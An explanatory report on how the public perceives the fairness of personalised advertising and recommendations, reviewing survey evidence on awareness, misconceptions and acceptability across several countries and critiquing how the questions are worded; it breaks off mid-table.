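# How the public judges the fairness of personalised advertising and recommendations

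## What personalisation is and what people mean by fair

Personalisation means using data about a user to choose what that user sees. Online platforms personalise the advertisements, videos, products and news they show, using data on what people have watched, searched for and bought, and on where their phones are. Researchers who study public opinion about personalisation ask whether people know it happens, accept it, worry about it and think it fair. Fairness is harder to ask about because people use the word for different things. Some are judging who gets which ad, others the use of the data, and others the fact that nobody told them.

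### From a watched video to an ad

Nadia, an invented user, watches a comparison of this year's new cars on YouTube. YouTube's *Ads on videos that you watch* lists the signals that may decide which ads she sees while signed in, including the types of video she has viewed, her location, age range and gender, the websites she visits and the apps on her phone. Nadia's phone places her in a suburb with a car dealer nearby. Google's *How personalized ads work* gives nearly the same example, in which someone who has watched a video about new cars may later see an ad for one.

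Nadia, who has no children, also searched for nappies last week, for her sister's child. Google guesses from people's activity which categories they belong to. Its *Frequently asked questions* gives the example of a nappy search, which can place a person under "Parents of toddlers". Google acknowledges that some of its estimates are wrong and lets users correct them or switch a category off. Until Nadia does, the mistake stays in her inferred profile, the interests and traits that a platform assigns to a user from that user's data.

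The dealer then buys advertising and picks an audience, such as people nearby who are interested in cars. This makes Nadia eligible to see the ad, but other advertisers want to reach her too, so an auction determines which ad appears. On Instagram, for instance, machine-learning software scores each competing ad on the advertiser's bid, the estimated rate at which people will act on the ad, and the ad's quality, then shows the ad with the highest total. A modest bid can therefore win if the estimated response rate is high.

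The videos on Nadia's homepage come from a recommender system, software that ranks videos, music, products or posts for each user. For the homepage, YouTube relies mainly on watch history and compares each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers. Nadia may see more car reviews there, and perhaps a camping film, because other people who watch car reviews also watch those. YouTube also uses location, language and time of day.

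If Nadia turns personalised ads off, Google will still choose ads using the time of day, her current location and the videos she has just been watching, so she could still see the car ad. Google calls such an ad non-personalised, although it depends on data about her in the ordinary sense, and she could not tell the two kinds of ad apart by looking. A survey respondent who talks about "personalised ads" may mean either kind.

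### Who picks the audience, and by what

The advertiser's choice of whom to target and the platform's choice of whom to show the ad raise separate questions of fairness. Targeted advertising shows an ad to selected people; experimenters often compare it with broad advertising, which goes to the general public. In ad delivery, the platform chooses who sees the ad within the audience the advertiser allows. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) recounts how criticism moved from targeting to delivery. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first changed how advertisers could target ads, especially for housing, jobs and credit. Concern then turned to discrimination that might arise in delivery, even with the advertiser's options restricted.

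Suppose an employer allows an audience of 10,000 people, half of them women, and pays to reach 2,000. The software predicts that men are more likely to click, so it shows the ad to 1,500 men and 500 women. The employer excluded nobody, but women saw the ad a third as often as men. Finding out whether real campaigns run this way requires audits of ad exposure, because individual users cannot see how many men and women were shown an ad. Someone who thinks the result is unfair might blame the employer or the software, and most survey items do not distinguish between the two.

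Demographic targeting selects people by traits such as race, gender, age, income or place, while behavioural targeting selects them by their searches, viewing or purchases. Google's *About demographic targeting* describes options for age, gender, parental status and household income, and gives the example of a women-only fitness studio that avoids showing its ads to men. As an example of behavioural targeting, a person looks for a running video on YouTube and, on a later visit, Google shows them an ad for running shorts. Google says that it does not show ads based on race, religion, sexual orientation or health, so an experiment about ads targeted by race tests people's principles more than their views of an option Google offers.

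Behavioural and demographic targeting overlap in practice. "Parents of toddlers" is a demographic category, but Google inferred it from a search. Someone who finds behavioural targeting fair and demographic targeting unfair would have trouble deciding whether the ad for toddler shoes that Nadia gets next is fair.

### Fairness as a person's own judgement

Computer scientists usually define fairness as a measurable property of a system's output. Demographic parity, a common standard, requires equal rates of a given outcome across groups. The employer's ad above would meet this standard if equal shares of the men and women in the audience saw the ad. Perceived fairness, by contrast, is a person's own judgement that a practice is fair. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, argue that a system may meet its formal criteria and still seem unjust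 to the people it affects.

Psychologists who study justice in organisations divide judgements of fairness into parts, and researchers who study algorithms have adopted the division. *Distributive* fairness concerns who gets what, measured against a norm such as equality, need or desert. *Procedural* fairness concerns how the decision is made, including whether the process is consistent and impartial and which facts about a person it takes into account. *Informational* fairness concerns whether people can learn how the decision was made. Nadia could object separately that she sees ads for cheap cars while a richer neighbour sees ads for better ones, that the platform used her location to choose them, and that nobody explained this to her.

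Researchers draw the boundaries between kinds of fairness differently. Lindermayr and colleagues group explanations with respectful treatment under a broader *interactional* fairness. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a review of the empirical studies, list *interpersonal* fairness as a fourth kind, which they define as not using protected data and respecting privacy. Yet *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) says that using race as an input to a hiring model may breach procedural fairness. The complaint "it should not have used my race" can therefore be classed as procedural or interpersonal, depending on the scheme.

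Ordinary people do not sort their reasons according to the textbook division. In *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, participants judged short cases of AI-based decisions and explained their judgments in their own words. The researchers identified 23 distinct codes in the explanations and grouped them under the human side of decision-making, the data, the properties of the tools and the social impact of AI, which does not clearly fit the textbook division.

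Lindermayr and colleagues suggest that people judge a system based on their own idea of how it works, which may be incomplete or wrong. If Nadia believes that her phone listened to a conversation about cars, she will judge the car ad as a product of eavesdropping. This is a hypothesis from a project at an early theoretical stage, but it is plausible.

Perceived fairness also differs from four other things that surveys measure, and one person can answer differently on each:

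| Measure | A question an interviewer might put | Nadia's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Did you know that YouTube can use your location to choose ads? | Yes, she did. |
| Acceptability | Is it acceptable for YouTube to use your location in this way? | No; she would rather it did not. |
| Concern | How worried are you about what companies do with your data? | Not very. She seldom thinks about it. |
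| Discomfort | How did the ad for toddler shoes make you feel? | Uneasy. She and her partner have been trying for a child. |
| Perceived fairness | Is this way of choosing ads fair? | Fair enough, since everybody gets the same treatment. |

The answers in the right-hand column are consistent with one another, but a newspaper could report Nadia as an opponent of personalisation or as a contented user, depending on which row the pollster had asked about. Even acceptability can involve two different judgements, since people may accept a personalised service more readily than the data collection it needs (the acceptability gap). Some researchers measure people's judgements separately. Participants in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) rated an algorithm's fairness, its objectivity, their trust in it and their support for it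 on four scales.

### How the question reaches the respondent

The wording of a survey determines much of what it can show about fairness, as the items in a recent questionnaire from Bangladesh illustrate. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, print a full survey in Bangla and English about ride-sharing fares, beauty filters, YouTube ads, study recommendations and AI assistants. Their abstract refers to findings, but they were still collecting data when they wrote, with a target of 450 to 500 respondents, and they report no response figures. The paper is therefore useful for deciding how to ask about fairness, but it provides no evidence of what Bangladeshis think.

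The advertising part opens with a story in which the respondent and a friend watch similar videos on YouTube. The respondent starts getting ads for expensive products, while the friend mostly gets ads for budget ones, and some of the ads both receive reinforce gender stereotypes. The respondent then learns that the ad system uses profile, watch history and location.

Straight after this, respondents answer the awareness item, which is whether they knew that YouTube personalises ads from those three kinds of data. By then everyone who has read the story knows, and it is easy to answer "yes". Some people will answer honestly about what they knew beforehand, but others will feel that they had more or less known it. The item would measure awareness better if it came before the story, and better still if respondents had to name the data themselves.

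The fairness item reads "Do you think this ad targeting is fair?" and offers fair, unfair and not sure. The "not sure" option is useful because people with no settled view don't have to invent one, as they do in the ride-sharing scenario used by Rasel and colleagues, which offers only fair and unfair. But the word "this" is ambiguous. The story contains a difference in price level, a set of stereotyped ads and a use of personal data, and "unfair" could refer to any of them.

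Respondents who chose "unfair" then give their reasons. They can tick that the targeting reinforces stereotypes, promotes expensive products they cannot afford, or ignores their needs, or they can write in another reason. All three printed reasons concern the resulting ads. A respondent who objects to the use of location, or to finding out only afterwards, must write that in. People tick boxes more readily than they write, so tallies from this item would probably understate procedural and informational objections. Respondents who answered "fair" are not asked why.

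The next items are about harm. Respondents answer "How would you feel if ads reinforced stereotypes?" with a number from 1 to 5, but the printed version doesn't label the ends of the scale. The question is also leading, because "stereotype" already implies disapproval and few people will report feeling good about one. Researchers who want to know whether people find an ad stereotyped could show them the ad without using the word. Another item is about whether targeting can influence identity or self-perception, which is a belief about effects that people could hold whatever their view on fairness. A third is about whether some groups are "affected more negatively", and this wording implies that there is some negative effect.

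In the last group of items, on context and control, respondents say whether personalisation is more acceptable in ads than elsewhere, whether ad control tools would change their view of its fairness, and whether customising their ad preferences would improve their experience. A "yes" to the item on control tools does not show whether personalisation would seem more or less fair. The item on customising mentions a benefit and no drawback, so large majorities in favour would be unsurprising and would be weak evidence of whether people would use the tools.

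There is some priming before any of this. Earlier in the survey, respondents say whether they have heard of "algorithmic bias" or "AI fairness", and then pick a meaning for algorithmic fairness from a list that includes equal treatment, avoiding bias against groups, and transparency. They arrive at the YouTube story with bias on their minds. (The item does have a use: an analyst could check whether people who define fairness as transparency judge the ads differently from people who define it as equal treatment.)

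Every respondent reads the same version of the YouTube story, so comparing answers across the five scenarios can show whether people judge ads more or less harshly than beauty filters, but not which detail of the ad story affected their judgement. Finding that out requires a vignette experiment, in which people judge short invented cases whose details vary at random. For example, half the respondents might read about stereotyped ads and half about ordinary ones, with everything else the same.

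### The pull of a favourable outcome

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, used random assignment to separate the influence of how a system treats the person judging it from the influence of how it treats groups. A single survey question mixes the two. In early 2019 they recruited 590 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The workers read that the marketplace was trying out an algorithm for awarding its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work.

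Each worker saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. In one version the rates were nearly equal, at 6.4% for men and 6.3% for women. In the other they were 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, with wide gaps by age and race too. The workers then gave their worker IDs, and the researchers told them they had passed or failed. The researchers had assigned these results at random, which they disclosed at the end. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had 579 responses to six statements about the process, each rated on a scale from 1 to 7.

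Failing lowered the average fairness rating by about 1.03 points, and seeing the unequal error rates lowered it by about 0.40. Failing lowered ratings even among workers who had expected to fail, so disappointed hopes do not explain all of the drop. How the organisation had built and run the algorithm, including whether staff reviewed its decisions, made no significant difference on average, although seeing the unequal error rates lowered ratings more when workers read that an outside company had built the system.

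The size comparison needs care because Wang and colleagues compared the effect of a personal verdict with that of a table of percentages, and a starker table might have had as large an effect. Their score also measures more than fairness. One of its six statements is that the process will make mistakes, and another is that it will lead to great hiring decisions. A worker who has just failed and thinks the result is wrong has reason to rate the algorithm as incompetent.

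The result is harder to apply to advertising, because it is often unclear which ad is the favourable one. In the Bangladeshi story, the respondent is shown expensive products and could feel complimented or pressured to spend, while the friend shown budget ads could feel slighted or well served. Job and housing ads are closer to the Mechanical Turk case, since a person can be worse off for missing one. Even so, the experiment gives a reason to distrust a simple average of users' ratings. People may call a platform's methods fair because they like what it shows them, and their approval is then weak evidence of how the platform treats anyone else.

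### One word, many measures

Studies often measure perceived fairness in different ways. Wang and colleagues averaged responses to six statements, for example, while Rasel and colleagues offer three boxes to tick. Starke and colleagues reviewed 39 empirical studies of how people perceive the fairness of algorithmic decisions. Seven used a single question, along the lines of "how fair did you perceive the decision?", and 16 adapted existing fairness scales from research on decisions by humans, such as managers. Three more inferred fairness from which algorithm people said they preferred. Starke and colleagues found no validated scale that measures the several parts of perceived fairness for algorithms.

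The studies' concepts of fairness varied as much as their scales. Most of the studies dealt with the fairness of outcomes, often without calling it distributive fairness. Computer scientists who wrote about procedural fairness tended to mean the choice of input data, whereas social scientists also meant consistency and the chance to have a decision reversed. These differences make contradictory results hard to interpret. One study in the review found that transparency raised perceived fairness, but another (the Mechanical Turk experiment) found no significant effect. The results could differ because of the settings, the participants or the questions they were asked.

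Eleven of the studies concerned criminal justice and seven concerned work, mostly hiring. Targeted advertising was only one of the remaining topics. At least 23 studies used data collected in the United States. The journal version, *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* by Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2022), covers 58 studies and reports the same variety of concepts and measures and the same reliance on Western democracies. The Bangladeshi survey was intended to fill the gap in research outside those countries.

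Better scales would not remove every difficulty, because all of these studies depend on what people say about themselves. Respondents may give the answer that sounds decent, especially about race or gender. They may also react differently to an invented story than to what appears on their own screen, a weakness of scenario studies that Rasel and colleagues acknowledge. People can also judge only what they know about. Nadia can say whether the car ad was fair, but she has no opinion about the job ad that the software showed to the man next door but not to her. An interviewer who described that ad in order to ask about it would change what she knows.

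## Surveys of what people know about personalisation

Knowing about personalisation can mean having heard of it, recognising where it happens, or knowing which data it uses. More people have heard of it than know the details. In 2019, between 50% and 70% of adults in three Western countries said they knew roughly what targeted advertising was, and a little over half thought that software tailors the ads on social media. People know less about the data used. In 2018, three-quarters of American Facebook users did not know that Facebook kept a list of their interests, and many people believe, without good evidence, that their phones pick up conversations for advertisers.

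Most of the national figures below come from polls conducted between 2016 and 2022, so they may be out of date. In Norway, the share of people with no awareness of algorithms fell by 18 percentage points in two years, and awareness elsewhere may have changed as much since it was polled.

### Hearing of targeted ads and spotting them

*Artificial Intelligence in Online Environments* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) describes the German part of a survey that the polling firm Dalia Research ran in three countries in autumn 2019. The survey had 1,065 respondents in Germany, 1,092 in Great Britain and 1,059 in the United States. Dalia used quotas so that each sample resembled the population in age, gender and education. But everyone had agreed to take an online survey, and nobody was over 65. In most surveys, older people know less about personalisation, so the results probably overstate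 awareness among adults as a whole.

Respondents first ticked the terms they were familiar with (knowing "more or less what they mean"). They then read a definition of AI technologies as self-learning programs that analyse personal data to customise what people see online. Finally, they ticked the situations where they thought such programs were common.

| | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
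|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar with the term** | | | |
| Artificial intelligence | 86% | 74% | 67% |
| Targeted/personalised advertising | 70% | 58% | 50% |
| Machine learning | 42% | 31% | 33% |
| Recommender systems | 34% | 12% | 12% |
| **Thinks AI is common in** | | | |
| Smart assistants | 70% | 66% | 63% |
| Search rankings | 59% | 52% | 48% |
| Ads on social media | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| News feeds on social media | 44% | 43% | 44% |
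| Partner suggestions on dating sites | 38% | 41% | 40% |

Germans were 20 points ahead of Americans in knowing the term "targeted advertising" but only two points ahead in recognising AI in social media ads. Their lead seems to be mostly in vocabulary. The same goes for recommender systems, where the translation may have helped. The German questionnaire uses *Empfehlungsdienste*, literally "recommendation services", which a German speaker can work out immediately, while "recommender system" is jargon in English. A British viewer who has never met the term may still know that Netflix suggests films based on what she has watched.

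In all three countries, more people recognised AI in social media ads than in news feeds, by 11 to 13 percentage points. One likely reason is that personalised ads are easier to notice. People who looked at a pair of shoes yesterday and see an ad for them today can tell why, whereas a friend's post looks the same whether or not software moved it to the top. Germany had a similar gap for recommendations, with 55% recognising AI in online shops and 43% on video streaming sites.

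The list of situations also included Wikipedia articles and the websites of local restaurants, which involve little or no personalisation. Most respondents left these unticked, so they were not simply ticking everything. However, an unticked box is weaker evidence of what a respondent knows than a ticked one. Half the German respondents finished the questionnaire of about 40 questions in 5.6 minutes or less, roughly eight seconds a question, and people in a hurry skip boxes. Others may know that ads are based on their searches but not think of this as AI. The true share who know that platforms personalise social media ads could therefore well be higher than 57%.

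### What American Facebook users knew

Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works* reports a survey from May and June 2018 whose respondents included 3,413 Facebook users. Of these users, 53% said they did not understand why certain posts appeared in their feed and others did not, including 20% who said they did not understand it at all well. Only 14% thought ordinary users had a lot of control over the feed, and 28% thought they had none.

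These answers are people's own judgements of how well they understand the feed, so a modest expert might give the same answer as a novice. Someone who knows that Facebook chooses which posts they see, but not why a cousin's holiday photos come first, could truthfully say they don't understand the feed. The 53% who said this therefore include an unknown number of people who were well aware of personalisation.

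*Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin and Rainie, 2019) reports on Pew's other Facebook survey, in which researchers sent 963 American users to their own "ad preferences" page in September 2018. The page showed part of each user's inferred profile, listing the interests and traits that Facebook had assigned to them. It contained at least some categories for 88% of users, and 21 or more for a third of users.

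Some 74% of all users said they had not known that the list of categories existed, and 12% said they had. Most of the rest had no categories, so the researchers did not ask them. Among users who did have categories, 84% had been unaware of the list. The question is a good one because everyone who answered it was looking at the same kind of page on their own account, and nobody needed to know what an algorithm was.

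Yet people thought platforms could compile such a list. In the survey from May and June, Pew also asked social media users how easily the platforms could work out certain things about them. Some 84% thought platforms could easily work out their race or ethnicity, 79% their interests, 71% their politics and 65% their religion. The two surveys had different respondents, but that doesn't explain such a large contrast. Many Americans seem to have believed that Facebook could infer their interests, but not to have known that it had already done so and would show them the result.

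Google's users had a similar gap in their knowledge. *Users' Activity Logs* (Alashwali, 2026) cites a study by Farke and colleagues of My Activity, the page where Google let people inspect the searches, places and videos it had stored. Only 12% of participants were "extremely aware" of the page, though most were moderately or somewhat aware of it, and 36% had visited it. The same review cites a study of smart speakers by Malkin and colleagues, in which fewer than half of the owners knew that the companies stored their voice recordings permanently, and 41.4% wrongly thought the storage was temporary.

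Alashwali's own data come from interviews in August 2021 with 30 Google account holders in Saudi Arabia. Some of them confused the browsing history on their own device with the activity log that Google keeps. Someone who makes this mistake could clear her browser history and think she has deleted the data behind her recommendations. Thirty interviews cannot show how common the confusion is, but they reveal errors that a pollster might not think to ask about.

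### When people rate their own awareness

*Kjennskap til algoritmer* ("Awareness of algorithms"; Gran, Booth and Bucher, 2021) reports surveys of a Norwegian web panel, with 1,558 respondents in autumn 2016 and 1,624 in autumn 2018. Respondents rated how familiar they were with the use of algorithms to present recommendations, ads and other online content. The question gave examples such as Spotify and YouTube.

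| Awareness of algorithms | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 40.6% |
| Low | 12.8% | 20.8% |
| Some | 20.4% | 26.2% |
| High | 6.4% | 9.8% |
| Very high | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Gran and colleagues had no data that could explain so large a change. They suspect it came from the European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018 and led to many on-screen requests for consent, and from the news that spring about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained the data of some 50 million Facebook users. Both explanations are plausible. Most people who left the "none" group seem to have moved up only slightly, since the "low" group grew by eight points and the two highest groups together grew by less than four.

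Gran and colleagues acknowledge that their question may overstate awareness, because respondents may boast, or understate it, because they may know what algorithms do without knowing the word. In the German survey a year later, 58% of respondents were familiar with "computer algorithms" and 70% with "targeted/personalised advertising", which suggests how much the word might matter. The 41% of Norwegian respondents who reported no awareness of algorithms should therefore not be read as the share who thought that everybody sees the same ads.

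Zarouali, Boerman and de Vreese (2021), in *Is this recommended by an algorithm?*, developed the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness scale, which measures four kinds of awareness separately. Its 13 items, each with a five-point answer, cover awareness that algorithms filter content, that they make decisions automatically, that users' own behaviour influences what the algorithms select, and that the selection raises ethical problems such as bias and loss of privacy. The ethics items are the closest to fairness, and a person could score low on them but high on filtering. Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş, in *Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness*, adapted the scale for Turkey with 414 undergraduates. The scale gives a fuller picture than a single rating, but respondents still rate themselves and may overstate what they know.

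### Why knowledge tests give lower figures

A test with right and wrong answers makes it harder for people to overstate what they know. For *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,014 American adults in August and September 2022, mostly online and with a few by telephone. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don’t Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, the survey included 17 true-or-false statements. Respondents could also say that they did not know, which makes it possible to compare people's confidence with their knowledge of the same fact. The middle column below shows everyone who did not say they didn't know.

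| Fact | Did not say "don't know" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| An online store may legally charge different prices depending on where people are | 62% | 37% |
| A travel site that compares air fares need not include the lowest ones | 51% | 28% |
| The federal health privacy law does not stop health apps from selling users' data to marketers | 55% | 18% |

In the test, 37% of respondents knew whether online stores may charge by location. If the researchers had merely asked people whether they knew, about 62% might have said yes, and a newspaper could have reported that most Americans understood the matter. The 25-point difference comes from people who thought they knew and were wrong.

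Some of the 37% who gave the right answer about online stores were guessing. If everyone who gave the wrong answer was also guessing, with an even chance of being right, then about as many people guessed correctly. Subtracting the 25% who were wrong from the 37% who were right leaves 12% who knew the answer. This correction is rough, but it shows how much a true-or-false score can overstate what people know.

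Guessing cannot explain the answers to the health question, because guesses would have split evenly and wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about two to one (37% to 18%). Many respondents must have believed that the law protected data that it does not protect. Someone who believes this may not object to a fertility app, but a pollster cannot infer from that whether she would accept the sale of her data.

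A yes-or-no awareness question can also reveal the answer, as the Bangladeshi questionnaire did, whereas on a test people have to give an answer that could be wrong.

However, the American test and the three-country survey are not directly comparable, because they differ in content as well as format. Recognising the phrase "targeted advertising" requires little knowledge, whereas the three statements above are mostly about what the law allows. Someone could get all three wrong and still be able to explain why she keeps seeing ads for a sofa she bought last week. Turow and colleagues wanted to know whether people could give informed consent to companies' use of their data, so the law was the right subject for their test.

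The Dutch survey by Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context*, shows what can go wrong with a test. In the summer of 2019 they gave 2,106 people five statements about algorithms in the media, all of which they considered false. The shares who answered "true" were:

- 54% for "completely independent, without human influence"
- 53% for always neutral, objective and free of bias
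- 44% for able to solve every problem in society
- 54% for equal to humans in critical reasoning and intelligence
- 64% for going to replace human workers in the media

As a group, the respondents did about as well as chance, which would have produced errors of 50% on every statement. This may be partly because every statement was false. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them, and here each agreement counted as a misconception. Whether software can reason as well as people and whether it will replace media workers are also much more open questions than they were in 2019, and Zarouali and colleagues themselves warned that some of the five statements might not remain misconceptions. The statement about bias is still the most clearly false and is the most relevant to fairness. Roughly half of Dutch adults agreed that algorithms were neutral, though some may have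 agreed without believing it.

### Who knows less

In nearly every survey that reports results by age or education, older people and people with less education know less about personalisation. The figures below are for people in Norway who had no awareness of algorithms and people in the Netherlands who thought algorithms were free of bias.

| Group | Norway, 2018: no awareness | Netherlands, 2019: "free of bias" |
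|---|---|---|
| Youngest (15–29; 18–34) | 27% | 42% |
| Middle (30–49; 35–54) | 26% | 44% |
| Oldest (50 and over; 55 and over) | 60% | 62% |
| Least education | 46% | 68% |
| Middle | 31% | 52% |
| Most education | 24% | 31% |

In both countries the middle-aged did about as well as the young, while people over about 50 did worse. In Norway the young and the middle-aged had still differed in 2016, when 48% of people aged 30 to 49 had no awareness, against 37% of the youngest group, but by 2018 the difference had gone. Pew's survey also found a decline with age among American Facebook users, with 59% of those aged 18 to 29 saying they had a good understanding of the news feed, compared with 38% of those aged 50 and over.

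Older people have had less schooling on average, so part of the age gap could be due to education. Zarouali and colleagues checked this with a regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. Age and education both still mattered, and a high level of education had the larger effect. But age, gender and education together explained only 11% of the variation in the number of misconceptions, so they are a poor guide to how many misconceptions a particular person holds.

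In Norway, 48% of women reported no awareness, compared with 34% of men, though Gran and colleagues say men may exaggerate. The Dutch result suggests that exaggeration doesn't fully explain the gap, because it doesn't help on a test, and 60% of women there agreed that algorithms were free of bias, compared with 46% of men. For *Being aware of algorithmic personalization?*, Eder and Sehl surveyed 3,030 people in Germany, France and the United Kingdom in January 2021 about the personalisation of news, and also found differences by age, gender and interest in politics.

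Where people get their information matters at least as much as their demographics. Among Dutch respondents who held all five misconceptions, 74% had no source of information about algorithms, compared with 20% of those who held none. People who relied on friends and family also made more mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for age, gender and education. But people with little interest in the subject may both avoid reading about it and answer carelessly, so this doesn't prove that more information would correct their misconceptions.

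### The belief that phones listen

Many people believe that phones listen to conversations to target ads, and the theory spreads easily among friends. For example, someone who talks to her sister about cars over lunch and sees a car ad that evening may conclude that her phone was listening. Somebody did target the ad, but probably without listening to her conversation.

Consumer Reports' *Is your smartphone secretly listening to you?* describes a May 2019 telephone survey of 1,006 American adults, in which 43% of smartphone owners believed their phone was recording conversations without permission. The question did not mention advertising, so the 43% may include people who were thinking of hackers or the government. In a June 2021 YouGov survey in Britain, two-thirds of adults remembered talking about a product and then seeing an ad for it, according to VideoWeek, and 34% of these blamed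 a device that listened unprompted. That is about 23% of all adults.

Some reports of such polls confuse seeing an ad that matches a conversation with believing that the conversation influenced it. Moneylife's *Are Smartphones Listening?* covers a survey by LocalCircles, an Indian polling platform, in which 67% of respondents said they had seen ads that followed their spoken conversations, up from 53% four years earlier. The article treats this as the share who believe their conversations may influence the ads. In Britain, almost exactly the same share of adults remembered such an ad, but only a third of them suspected the phone. The Indian figure is therefore better evidence of how many people notice a match than of how they explain it.

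Smartphones can record people secretly. Consumer Reports notes that researchers have looked for signs that phones do this to target ads and have found none. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also says in *Is my phone listening to me?* that there is no evidence of it. It attributes the uncanny ads to data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, and to advertising platforms that track people across the web and make educated guesses about what they will buy. Nadia had watched a video about new cars and lives near a dealer, which is enough to explain the ad. She also sees many ads a day and is bound to remember the one that matched her lunch conversation.

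Marketers have sometimes reinforced the belief that phones listen to conversations to target ads. Cox Media Group, an American media company, promoted an "active listening" service for targeting ads, then said after press coverage that its businesses did not listen to any conversations and that it regretted the confusion. The programmer Simon Willison, who quotes the statement on his blog, rejects the argument that the belief is harmless because it at least alerts people to creepy practices. People who suspect the microphone are more alert to tracking than people who have never thought about it, but they will look for protection in the wrong place. Nadia could switch off the microphone for every app and still get car ads because of her viewing history.

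In *My phone must be listening!*, Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025) surveyed 886 internet users in the United States, the Netherlands and Poland about the belief that phones listen to people's conversations. Whether or not the belief is true, they consider it worth studying because people who hold it may watch what they say near their devices.

Young people know more than older people by most of the measures above, but in the British poll Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most likely to suspect their devices. Being used to personalisation evidently does not teach people how it works. A yes-or-no awareness question would count all of these suspicious users as aware. If Lindermayr and colleagues are right that people judge a system by their own idea of how it works, some people who call targeted ads unfair are objecting to a practice that nobody has shown to exist.

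### Whether knowing more makes people harsher

*To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware* (Grant, 2021), an English summary of the Norwegian research, reports that people with higher awareness were more distinctly positive or negative about algorithmic recommendations, while those with low awareness tended to be neutral or to say they didn't know. Gran and colleagues sorted the respondents into types, including a "critical" type, 10% of the sample, who had high or very high awareness. Of these, 88% disliked algorithmic ads. The "affirmative" type, 12% of the sample, mostly liked algorithmic ads and recommendations, and 72% of them had some or high awareness. Both types were mainly men, and the affirmative ones were on average five years younger than the critical ones. The researchers defined the types using both awareness and attitudes, so the types cannot show that one causes the other.

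As awareness of algorithms rose in Norway between 2016 and 2018, people who knew of them became more favourable to recommendations on services such as Spotify, and less favourable to algorithmic selection in social media and online newspapers. Their attitudes to ads did not change significantly. These mixed results suggest that knowledge does not simply make people harsher. However, the researchers asked only people with some awareness about their attitudes, and by 2018 this group included many newcomers, who may have had different tastes.

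Comparisons between groups in the three-country survey conflict on whether people who know more about personalisation accept it less. Germans were the most familiar with targeted advertising and the least accepting of personalisation, while Americans were the least familiar and the most accepting. But acceptance also tended to fall with age, and older people generally know less. Both patterns are weak evidence about the effect of knowledge, because countries and generations differ in so much else, including their experience of privacy law.

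Two studies took a more direct approach and showed people their own data. Participants in the study by Farke and colleagues tended to become less concerned about Google's data collection after seeing their activity page, but half of the Facebook users Pew surveyed were uncomfortable with the list of categories Facebook had assigned them. Pew had not asked how they felt beforehand, so they may already have been uncomfortable.

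The researchers asked whether people liked personalisation, accepted it, worried about it or felt comfortable with it, but not whether they thought it fair. Of the beliefs reported, the Dutch belief in neutral algorithms seems the most likely to affect judgements of fairness, since a person who thinks that software cannot be biased has little reason to suspect that it treats women or poorer people worse. Zarouali and colleagues did not ask their respondents whether they thought the algorithms were fair.

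## Surveys of what people accept, by service, data and country

Most people in Western surveys accept personalised recommendations for films and shopping, but they are much less willing to accept personalised political ads or the data collection that personalisation depends on. In the 2019 survey of Germany, Great Britain and the United States, most respondents in each country found personalised services more acceptable than the collection of the data used for them. Polls about ads alone give mixed results, partly because some pollsters mention that ads keep a service free and others don't. There is less evidence from outside the West, but in a 2023 survey people in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan saw more benefit in targeted ads than Americans did, and worried less about security and privacy.

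### Services, traits and data

In their three-country survey, Kozyreva and colleagues asked how acceptable it was for websites to use data about people's past activities to personalise services such as film recommendations. They also asked about using traits, such as age or political views, to personalise ads, and about recording data such as location history. Each question had four possible answers, from "not acceptable at all" to "very acceptable". The upper half of the table combines the two favourable answers, and the lower half combines the two unfavourable ones.

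| | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable** | | | |
| Recommendations for films and music | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| Recommendations for shopping | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Personalised search results | 63% | 60% | 71% |
| Using the videos people have watched | 44% | 52% | 62% |
| Using their purchase history | 44% | 47% | 51% |
| Using their likes and shares | 43% | 54% | 65% |
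| **Unacceptable** | | | |
| Personalised political ads | 61% | 61% | 51% |
| Using political views for ads | 71% | 59% | 49% |
| Using sexual orientation for ads | 71% | 62% | 51% |
| Using whom people contact, and how often | 77% | 66% | 60% |
| Using their location history | 69% | 57% | 55% |
| Using their browsing and search history | 63% | 58% | 53% |

Americans were the most accepting in every row. The gap between Americans and Germans was widest for political views and for likes and shares, at 22 percentage points each. It was 12 points for shopping recommendations.

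Small majorities in Germany and Great Britain rejected personalised newspaper front pages and personalised social media feeds, while about 60% of Americans accepted both. Some of the German and British respondents who rejected personalised feeds probably used one every day without realising it.

Age and gender were the only traits that a majority in all three countries would let advertisers use. Most Americans also accepted the use of ethnicity (57%), marital status (62%) and personality (68%), but not household income, which Google lets advertisers use to choose an audience.

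Although acceptance differed between the countries, similar shares of respondents were somewhat or very concerned about their privacy online (82% in Germany, 81% in Great Britain and 82% in the United States). Left-wing and right-wing respondents also gave similar answers to all these questions, which is unusual for questions about regulating companies.

### How the acceptability gap is computed

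To compute the gap, Kozyreva and colleagues compared each respondent's average rating for services with the same person's averages for traits and for data. Suppose Nadia rates four items of each kind, fewer than in the real survey, from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 4 (very acceptable).

| | Nadia's ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
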